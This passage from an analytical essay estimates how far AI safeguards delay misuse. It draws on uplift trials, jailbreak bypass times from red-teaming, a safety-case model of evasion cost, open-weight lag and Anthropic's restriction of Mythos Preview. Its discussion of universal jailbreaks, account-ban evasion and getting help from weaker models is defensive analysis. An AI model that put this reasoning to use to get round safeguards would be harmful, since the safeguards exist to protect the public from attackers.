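On computer tasks the effect is much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. Anyone who assumed that laboratory work would speed up by the same factor would have considerably overestimated the effect Hong and colleagues found. Estimating the length of a bomb program from the Livermore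 design would be a similar mistake, because it would omit the time needed to obtain plutonium.

No randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. The closest substitute is a small exercise in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. Novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a virus with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, which was already downloadable. The plans written with Beam scored lower. Because the exercise compared two models, it tested what releasing Beam would add, not what AI adds beyond what the internet offers. Nobody tried the plans out. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

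The delay is understandable, since METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million and four people worked on it for over a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes a new trial every six months or so, which would at least keep the results from being several model generations old.

### From completion rates to delay

A trial measures a difference in how many people finish or how quickly they finish. A difference in how many finish can be converted into a length of time by assuming that people keep trying and have the same chance of finishing in every eight-week period. The average wait is then eight weeks divided by that chance. For novices with only the internet, the chance is 6.6%, so the average wait would be 8 / 0.066, or about 121 weeks.

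Hong and colleagues estimate from their model that AI makes novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks. That raises the chance to 8.7 percent and shortens the average wait to 92 weeks, so taking the AI away would delay the average novice by 29 weeks. But the interval around 1.32 runs from 0.69 to 2.35. Taking the AI away would shorten the average wait by about 55 weeks at the lower end and lengthen it by about 70 at the upper end.

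The assumption of a constant chance of success is also doubtful. People learn from failed attempts, which raises their chances, but they also get discouraged and stop. They differ in ability too. If a few participants were able to finish and the rest never would have, an average wait of 121 weeks would not be accurate for either group.

The average may also be the wrong quantity to measure. Five people finished within eight weeks without any AI, so among 76 people trying at once, AI could have brought the first success forward by a few weeks at most. The same help might save months for one person working alone. Estimating the date of the first success therefore requires an assumption about how many people are trying, which a trial can't provide.

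Differences in speed are already in units of time, but saving time on one task may not shorten the whole project. The AI group grew cells about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study. Yet Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in the time to complete all the core tasks. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so growing cells may not have been what held them up.

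The organizers also supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. Someone who had to obtain these first might take so long that faster laboratory work would make no difference. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to have allowed for such obstacles. They thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

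Finally, the models in the trial ran without safety filters, and the comparison group had no AI. The 29 weeks are therefore an estimate of what a filter would be worth if it blocked all useful help and nobody could get it from another model.

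## Estimating how much an AI safeguard slows an attacker

A safeguard is any measure that prevents people from using an AI model to do harm, or makes it harder, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, or closing the accounts of people who keep asking. Real filters let some useful help through, and people who work at it can usually get more. Testers often report a safeguard's strength as a bypass time, the working time they needed to get forbidden help from the guarded model. A safeguard with a bypass time of seven hours could delay an attack by months or not at all, depending on how often the attacker has to repeat the work and what else is delaying the attack.

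In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how to use bypass times to estimate harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and theirs involves a hypothetical developer. They wrote it because safeguard test results are hard to connect to decisions. Risk modelers, in turn, need to account for safeguards when they estimate harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that the harm from a model depends on whether people can get around its safeguards, and that modeling this explicitly will matter more as safeguards improve.

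### From testers' hours to successful attacks

The hypothetical developer is worried about novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The estimate takes five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get answers out of the guarded assistant. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant), and plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent. This is the evasion-cost curve.
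3. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time. They draw one for a novice with no assistant and one for a novice with an unguarded assistant.
4. The developer shifts the unguarded curve to the right, adding at each point the time a novice would have spent on evasion by then. This gives the curve for the guarded assistant.
5. Experts estimate how long people would keep trying before they gave up. Clymer and colleagues call this the willingness-to-pay distribution, since novices pay in time.

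The shift in the fourth step follows this equation:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of answers a novice has received, Q is the number a novice can use per month, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 120 answers and a novice can use 20 a month. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the project takes six months. If it takes half a day to get each answer past the safeguards, the project takes 60 days longer, or eight months in total.

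The same safeguard would delay the novice far less if one method of getting past it worked for every request. Testers call a method of getting past safeguards a jailbreak, and one that works across many requests a universal jailbreak. If a universal jailbreak takes a week to find and keeps working, E(r) is a week whether the novice wants one answer or 120. An estimator therefore needs the whole E(r) curve, because a single bypass time gives only one point on it.

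Testers whose accounts keep getting banned get little testing done, so Clymer and colleagues would let them continue after a ban and add a penalty to their time. A second team would set the penalty by trying to get new accounts and measuring how long it takes. Some ways of getting accounts are illegal, so experts would have to guess how long those take.

The developer then calculates the risk from each curve:

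risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The calculation gives the risk with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant, and with a guarded assistant. The risk the developer adds by releasing the guarded assistant is the risk with that assistant minus the risk with none.

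### How two months can halve the successes

The numbers in this example are also invented. People persist for three months on average, and their chance of giving up is the same in every month. Persistence then follows an exponential distribution, so the share still trying after t months is e^(−t/3). Everyone who persists for as long as the task requires succeeds, and nobody succeeds sooner.

| | Months needed | Share who last that long | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
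|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 | 1.8% | 18 |
| Unguarded assistant | 6 | 13.5% | 135 |
| Guarded assistant | 8 | 6.9% | 69 |

The three rows match the three histories of the Soviet bomb. An unguarded assistant resembles full publication, a guarded one resembles leaky secrecy, and having no assistant resembles secrecy without leaks. The safeguard delays the attacker by two months, four fewer than it would if the attacker could not bypass it.

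Those two months lengthen the project by a third but cut the number of successes by about half. Of the 135 people who would have succeeded with the unguarded assistant, 69 still succeed two months later, and 66 give up first. An estimator should report both the delay and the drop in successes, so that readers know how many people gave up and how soon the remaining attacks could come.

Delay and deterrence also vary separately. If people persist for m months on average, an extra d months of work stops a share 1 − e^(−d/m) of those who would have succeeded. For the two-month safeguard, this gives:

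| Average persistence | Share of successes prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% |
| 3 months | 49% |
| 12 months | 15% |
| 4 years | 4% |

Stalin's government after Hiroshima would belong at the bottom of the table, so historians can discuss how secrecy affected it almost entirely in terms of delay. Someone who tries to misuse an AI model out of idle malice belongs near the top.

The result depends on how attackers' persistence times are distributed, as well as on their average. The same safeguard would stop every attacker if they all gave up after exactly seven months, but none if they all lasted nine. Clymer and colleagues leave the distribution to expert judgment. They describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and this one may be the hardest to estimate because nobody has a sample of would-be attackers to measure.

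A safeguard that deters some attackers can delay the first successful attack by more than it slows any individual attacker. Suppose ten attackers a year start at random times. With an unguarded assistant, one who will eventually succeed starts about every 9 months and takes six months, so the first success comes after about 15 months on average. With a guarded assistant, one starts about every 17 months and takes eight, so the first success comes after about 25. Slower work accounts for only two of those ten extra months. If a thousand attackers all started on the same day, the safeguard would delay the first success by just two months, because at least one of them would certainly persist.

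*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) applies the distinction to safeguards that a skilled user can remove altogether. They hardly delay that user, but they still deter some opportunistic users. In the paper's model, such safeguards can be worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs, among other things, the trouble they cause for people doing defensive work.

### Published bypass times

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, has the clearest comparison in hours. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in one leading model, and over seven hours in another released six months later. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

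Protection also varied by subject. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The best time a developer quotes may therefore apply only to its best-defended subject.

The second model in the institute's comparison took about 40 times as long to bypass as the first, but either bypass would delay the hypothetical novices very little. The longer one took seven hours, about one working day. A single delay of that length in a six-month project would prevent between one and two percent of successes. To lose two months, or about 340 working hours, a novice would have to take nearly fifty times as long as the institute's expert, or find a new jailbreak nearly fifty times.

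The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. A developer that quickly fixes each vulnerability can also make an attacker start again. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its safeguards every 24 hours.

OpenAI relies on this kind of repetition. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a new model's abilities and safeguards, suggests that someone planning a biological attack would need tailored help with many successive problems. Refusals, blocks and bans would then create "meaningful friction" even if a single answer got through. OpenAI presents this as a hypothesis and does not estimate the friction in hours.

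In the July 2026 system card for its earlier model GPT-5.6, OpenAI made a stronger claim about cyberattacks. These take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argued that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort would grow exponentially with the number of exchanges. That is true if one refusal forces the attacker to start over. With a 90 percent chance of getting past the safeguards at each exchange, an attacker would have to start about 24 times on average to complete 30 exchanges in a row, and about 556 times to complete 60. But if the attacker can retry only the exchange that failed, completing 60 exchanges takes about 67 tries in total, twice as many as completing 30. Account bans could make having to start over more realistic, while a universal jailbreak would remove the need for a new jailbreak at each exchange.

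*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some of them within hours. This gives a rough idea of how long it takes to break the model's safeguards. As of late October 2026, the institute does not seem to have published a newer comparison of expert hours across models.

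Other recent results use different units:

- **Dollars.** The research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. An attacker with less than $30,000 might not want to spend half of it on access, but would have no need to if a weaker model was good enough.
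- **Refusal rates.** On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 percent. If every try had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 12 tries with Astra and between two and three with Sol. Real attackers learn from refusals and change their approach, so the true ratio could be quite different.

A refusal rate can also make the newest model look safer than it is. OpenAI says it expected its older models to do worse on one fixed set of jailbreaks in the system card, because attacker models had written those prompts to defeat past models.

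### Who runs the tests

A developer usually wants to release its model, and a long bypass time is an argument for doing so. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch based partly on an internal report, which the system card summarizes. OpenAI reasonably withheld details that might help attackers, but this leaves outsiders in a similar position to readers of Gordon Dean's 1950 estimate, who got the conclusion without the calculation.

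OpenAI also had four private firms look for jailbreaks in Astra, and they found none that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging because the firms had advantages over a real attacker. They had tested earlier OpenAI models, so they knew the company's policies and could refine their methods. They could also see which layer of the safeguards had blocked a request. But the firms have a long relationship with OpenAI and presumably hope for more work, which might make them lenient, though a testing firm that never finds anything may also lose its contract.

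A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked enough forbidden behavior, and OpenAI rated its severity partly by how well the model still worked afterwards. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacking software, which the company says it then mitigated. So "no qualifying jailbreak" from the four firms doesn't mean that nobody got past the safeguards during testing.

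OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, so nobody can convert their result into a bypass time. If testers work for H hours without success, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, they can be 95 percent confident that the average bypass time is more than about H/3. For example, 300 hours without success would imply an average of at least about 100 hours, while 30 hours would imply at least about 10.

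Clymer and colleagues suggest several ways to keep testers motivated. The developer would pay contractors a bonus for defeating safeguards, drop those who do much worse than the others, and hire nobody who owns shares in the company. It would also run a public competition that pays only for success. These rules address the testers' incentives, but the developer could still choose which results to publish, or stop testing after a favorable one.

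The UK institute doesn't sell models, but it needs the companies' cooperation to test unreleased ones. It didn't name the two models in its comparison, so customers can't tell which one took ten minutes.

Even honest, motivated testers differ from attackers in ways that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Testers are usually more skilled, so their times are too short for a typical novice. But there are few testers, so their times can be too long for a large group of attackers. Suppose each person needs 500 hours on average to find a jailbreak, with a constant chance of success per hour. A hundred people searching independently would find the first one after about five hours each on average. If the finder shares it, the other 99 don't need to keep searching.

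Testers may also know the answer they are looking for, or learn from the developer's grading that they have found it. A novice can't always tell a good answer from a bad one and may lose weeks acting on a bad one. Clymer and colleagues suggest a more realistic test in which testers don't know the answers and are penalized heavily for each wrong submission. The UK AI Security Institute warns that getting a model to comply may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to use.

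### What else the attack is waiting for

Bypass time delays an attack only if it extends the longest chain of required tasks. Suppose the novices in the invented example also need materials, which take nine months to obtain whatever help they get, and can question the assistant in the meantime. They get their answers after six months without a safeguard or eight with one, but they can't attack until month nine either way, so the safeguard causes no delay. If the materials took seven months, the safeguard would delay the attack by one month.

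Clymer and colleagues' equation leaves this out, because it adds all the evasion time to the time a novice invests. They concede that some of their model's assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Here, a conservative developer would count only the evasion time that an attacker couldn't overlap with waiting for something else. The safeguard might still deter people who are waiting for materials, since it gives them more work and more chances to get caught.

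Laboratory skill could limit a safeguard's value in another way. In their trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear gain from unguarded models in completing the core laboratory tasks. Suppose unguarded help shortened the invented project only from 12 months to 11. About 26 people in a thousand would succeed with it and 18 without it, so even a perfect safeguard would prevent only about eight successes. An estimator should measure the uplift from the unguarded model first, because that is the most a safeguard can remove.

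Cyberattacks don't need a laboratory, so access to the model is more likely to determine how long they take. They can also be much quicker. In OpenAI's tests, Astra developed a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Spending seven hours bypassing a safeguard adds little to a six-month project but more than half to a 12-hour one. Attackers may still need more than the model, though. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that shortages of skill, hardware and money hold back even mid-tier governments and criminal groups attempting the most damaging attacks.

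Safeguards also slow legitimate users, much as wartime secrecy slowed the physicists who were keeping the secrets. Security researchers often write a trial attack to prove that a weakness is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks with its standard safeguards, compared with 92 percent under the settings for vetted defenders. To estimate the lead that safeguards give defenders, an estimator has to subtract the defenders' delay from the attackers', as with a government's lead over a rival.

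### Repeatable tests and short-lived results

In some ways this evidence is much better than the historical record. Nobody can rerun the Soviet program without Klaus Fuchs, but a developer can repeatedly give the same requests to the same model with and without a safeguard. It can also randomly assign people to an assistant with the safeguard, an assistant without it, or no assistant. Hong and colleagues' trial had only the last two groups. Adding the first would measure the safeguard's effect on finished work without the chain of assumptions in Clymer and colleagues' model. It would be expensive, though, because detecting the difference between 13.5 and 6.9 percent in the invented example would take about 330 people in each group.

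Developers can also often see from their logs what an account asked for, which requests failed and when the user stopped, whereas historians have to infer from scattered papers who read a stolen document. Logs could help estimate how long people persist, which is the least certain part of the model. They would need careful interpretation, because a user who stops may have given up, opened another account or switched to another AI model, and many people who trigger the filters mean no harm.

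One advantage of the historical record is that the date of the Soviet test is known. There is no such date for the attacks that Clymer and colleagues consider, just as there was none for the German bomb. Researchers can measure how long parts of the work take, but they have no completed case with which to check the total.

Methods also spread faster than they did in the 1940s. The Soviet program kept Fuchs's information from most of its own scientists, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for every user of the model. After that, testers' average time to find a jailbreak no longer applies, because attackers only need enough time to copy the posted one.

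Clymer and colleagues simulate this with novices who start at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless, and each novice then continues from the point already reached, at the speed of someone with an unguarded assistant. In the invented example, someone four months into the eight-month project is halfway through and would need three more months instead of four. Because attempts take so long, the risk rises gradually. With the settings Clymer and colleagues chose, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who responds within one month has time to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

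That margin depends on the attack being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work.

Any measured bypass time can become outdated within weeks, because a repair can lengthen it and a new jailbreak can shorten it. The safeguards' developer therefore keeps testing after release, with testers who watch social media and black markets for new methods. A published figure should include the date of the test and the version of the safeguards. The institute's seven-hour figure, for example, describes a model from 2025, and by late 2026 its safeguards and attackers' methods will have had a year to change.

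## Estimating when the same capability becomes available elsewhere

Even a safeguard that nobody can bypass only delays attackers until they can get the same help somewhere else. Calendar delay is the time between the release of a safeguarded capability and the date misusers can get the same capability by any route. They have four main routes:

- Someone shares a working bypass for the guarded model.
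- Someone steals or copies the model.
- A rival developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.
- A developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't enforce safeguards on it.

Misusers need only one route, so the first to open ends the delay:

calendar delay = earliest of the four dates − release date

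The fastest route to a capability determines when it becomes available elsewhere, so slowing any other route makes no difference. This differs from the date of a bomb, which depended on the slowest chain of tasks needed to build it.

### An invented release

Suppose a company releases a guarded model and then considers two improvements to its safeguards. The numbers are months after release.

| Safeguards | Shared bypass | Open-weight model | Less guarded rival | Theft | Calendar delay |
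|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| Stronger | 9 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| Much stronger | 24 | 6 | 8 | 20 | 6 |

The first improvement postpones the bypass by six months but adds only three months of calendar delay. The second postpones the bypass by another fifteen months but adds no further delay, because the open-weight model comes out first.

Nobody knows these dates in advance. If the numbers in the table are only averages, and each route is equally likely to open in any month, the first route opens after about 1.5 months with the original safeguards, 2.2 with the stronger ones and 2.6 with the strongest. The second improvement now adds about twelve days, because it helps when the other routes open late. All three delays are also much shorter than in the table, since any of four routes might open early. The real delays probably fall between these estimates and the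 table's, because a rival can't finish a comparable model the day after the release.

A short delay on the earliest route to a capability can matter more than a long delay on another route. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights (parameters) of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. It gave the model's skill at attacking software as the reason, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An observer told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. If GLM-5.3 was the earliest route to some ability, the decision added two weeks to that ability's calendar delay.

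### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight route is the easiest to measure, because the release dates are public and anyone can test the models. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch compares models using an index that combines many standard tests. For each day in the period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

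This definition of catching up is generous because an open-weight model only has to come out ahead in 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. Noisier scores therefore make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required a higher score instead, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyberattacks, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. For most of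 2025, it had found lags of six to ten months.

AISI warns that these results don't support inferences about other capabilities, so someone worried about biological weapons can't assume the same lag of four to seven months. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Later estimates of the lag have used different measures. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called its report partly advocacy. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of cyber benchmarks.

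| Source | Date | Measured on | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The latest figures are from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put one open-weight model 93 days behind the closed models and another 177 days behind.

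All these figures measure how far an open-weight model trails the closed model it has caught up with. Calendar delay is the time from a closed model's arrival until an open-weight model matches it, which may not have happened yet. The two are equal only if the gap stays the same. The gap may have widened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at finding and exploiting software flaws than earlier models. A second-hand summary of Epoch AI's analysis on jc-aiwiki (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months.

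This makes a large difference to a forecast. Adding the lag of four to seven months to April 2026 gives an open-weight match between August and November 2026. If open-weight models instead kept following the old trend at the same distance, they would take another seven months, and the match would come between March and June 2027. LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model* reports that in June Z.ai's leaders were aiming for a "Mythos-class" model within six to nine months, which falls between the two forecasts. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump.

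Barry's lag of six to seven months points to different dates depending on where the count starts. Counting back from late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due, gives about February, before Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October, which gives the weeks around Mythos Preview's announcement. The lag alone therefore doesn't show whether the open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview.

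### What an equal score leaves out

Two models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two.

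Other errors can have the opposite effect, making the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. According to the LessWrong analysis, testers often use these models through outside companies, which may run them badly.

Two tests from autumn 2026 show that the estimate depends heavily on what counts as success. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED story, an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved 81 percent. The security company Hacktron gave two closed and three open-weight models a working attack on widely used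 web software and asked them to adapt it to a different server. Hacktron's *php2shell* reports that both closed models succeeded in under seven hours and that none of the open-weight models succeeded.

These results are compatible because Vals gave credit for each objective, while Hacktron required a complete attack, which a model fails if it can't do one of the steps. The gap was also wider on the harder of Vals's two networks, where OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's completed 21. Hacktron sells security services and tried only one attack, so its result is weak evidence of a general gap. But an estimator who cares about completed attacks should give more weight to tests that require one.

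A weaker model can be more useful than a stronger one if it is cheaper to run. Mediafax reports that an attempt in Vals's test cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and between $17 and $46 with GPT-6 Sol. As a hypothetical example, if one model succeeds in a tenth of attempts at $3 each and another succeeds in half of attempts at $30 each, the first costs $30 per success and the second $60. But cheap attempts don't help with a step that the model never gets right.

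Attackers also differ in what they can run. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, needs 64 or more specialized chips. A criminal group might rent these, but a novice with a laptop would have to use the model through a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. The calendar delay therefore ends earlier for the group than for a novice who wants to stay unobserved.

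Finally, a somewhat weaker open-weight model that cooperates may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger guarded model that refuses. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said in June 2026 that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

### Learning from closed models

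Developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, part of the four to seven month lag is the time they take to copy closed models, and they would be further behind without those models to learn from.

Tests of Kimi K3 by the UK and US governments' testing institutes provide some indirect evidence. The institutes found that it was the best open-weight model at attacks but far behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. This would make sense if closed models refuse to write attacks, because a developer who copies their answers would then have few attacks to copy.

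Z.ai says it made progress in another way. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model to do particular tasks. The model's cyber skills grew faster than the company expected. This suggests that open-weight developers can quickly improve their models' attack skills through practice. It doesn't show how much they still depend on closed models, because post-training can also use another model's answers.

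Distillation gives developers an extra reason to restrict access, since rivals can't easily copy a model they can't query. Restricting a model might therefore lengthen the open-weight lag as well as keep misusers away from the original. Most of the closed models behind the published lags were on sale to anyone, so the lag behind a restricted model could be longer. It is hard to estimate how much longer, because open-weight developers have always had closed models to learn from. Historians have the same problem in estimating how long secrecy delayed weapons programs, because no program ever had full publication to serve as a comparison.

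### Mythos Preview as a natural experiment

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best-documented case so far. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, sets out who could use it and when:

- March 2026: several companies are already using the model.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, access for defensive work. Over 40 unnamed organizations also get access.
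- 19 May: IBM announces that it has joined.
- 2 June: Anthropic adds about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

Chinese and Russian companies could not get the model at any point, and neither could independent security researchers.

According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Glasswing announcement. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by May GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, so Anthropic's lead on that test had lasted only weeks.

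Mythos Preview's lead lasted longer on other tests. Mosk cites a benchmark for developing attacks on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and GLM-5.2 21.4. GPT-5.5 also had safeguards against serious cyber misuse, so its release did not by itself give attackers what Anthropic was withholding.

The calendar delay for Mythos Preview therefore depends on the ability. Attackers can study a published security fix to learn what was wrong with the software, then attack people who haven't installed it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The two tests differ too much to show that the models are equally good. But if GLM-5.3 is good enough for attackers,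 the delay for this ability ended when Z.ai published the weights. If Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule, that was at the end of August, a little under five months after the Glasswing announcement. Hacktron's test suggests that the delay for harder attacks had not yet ended in the autumn.

Anthropic did not cause all of the five-month delay. OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 long before Anthropic announced anything, so its release date isn't evidence of the restriction's effect. Anthropic also chose the starting date. If it had waited until June to announce, the delay would look two months shorter, though misusers would have gained the capability on the same day. Z.ai itself added two weeks. In June, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted access to two later Anthropic models one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. This changed who could learn from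 American models while researchers were measuring the gap. As with the Soviet program in August 1945, the dates alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

OpenAI limits the advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to vetted defenders, but this restriction is harder to study than Anthropic's. Mosk could compare companies because Anthropic named its launch partners and the date. A study of Astra would need a similar list of who got which functions and when. On 5 November OpenAI also announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for selected customers. Mediafax reports that OpenAI named Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among the model's users, and all three had already worked with Mythos Preview. If they fix more flaws this winter, it will be hard to tell which developer's model was responsible. There is also no clear date when another model matched Astra, because the Vals test compared DeepSeek with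 GPT-6 Sol rather than with Astra.

### What defenders did with the time

Mosk compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic had barred since September 2025 for reasons unrelated to Glasswing. The comparison assumes that without Mythos Preview, disclosures of software flaws would have changed by the same proportion in both groups. Mosk found no sign that the groups were diverging before the launch, and no effect when he tested a launch date one year earlier.

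The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month each, and took no longer to fix them. According to a post that Mediafax reprints, the increase was about 120 percent relative to the Chinese companies but only about 40 percent relative to 26 large companies from elsewhere. Those 26 companies could buy the best public American models, and some may have been among the unnamed organizations with access. The 120 percent figure therefore probably includes some of the general benefit of American AI, and the 40 percent figure may miss some of the benefit of Mythos Preview.

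After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. This shift helped the other companies, but it also raised disclosures in the groups Mosk used for both comparisons, so he may have underestimated the effect.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous fourteen months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and its engineers' improved techniques for directing them. So Mozilla might have made some of the 423 fixes without Mythos Preview.

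It is less certain that attackers lost anything. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies, but Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws did not change. If disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same, the share falls by half even if no attacker is worse off. Mosk thinks defenders found flaws before attackers could. This is plausible because most of the decline was in flaws that attackers were already using when the flaws became public, but a fall in the number exploited would have been stronger evidence.

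### Why a quiet period proves little

People often judge a restriction by whether anything bad has happened since, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often attacks would have happened without the restriction, which nobody knows. Suppose a new ability, if unrestricted, would cause one publicly known major attack a year on average, arriving at random. The chance of three months without an attack would be e^(−0.25), or 78 percent. If a successful restriction prevents all such attacks, three months without one multiply the odds that it worked by only 1/0.78, or about 1.3. If the ability would have caused an attack every month on average, the same three months would multiply the odds by about 20.

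Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Mosk's catalogs record when exploitation became public, which can be long after it began.

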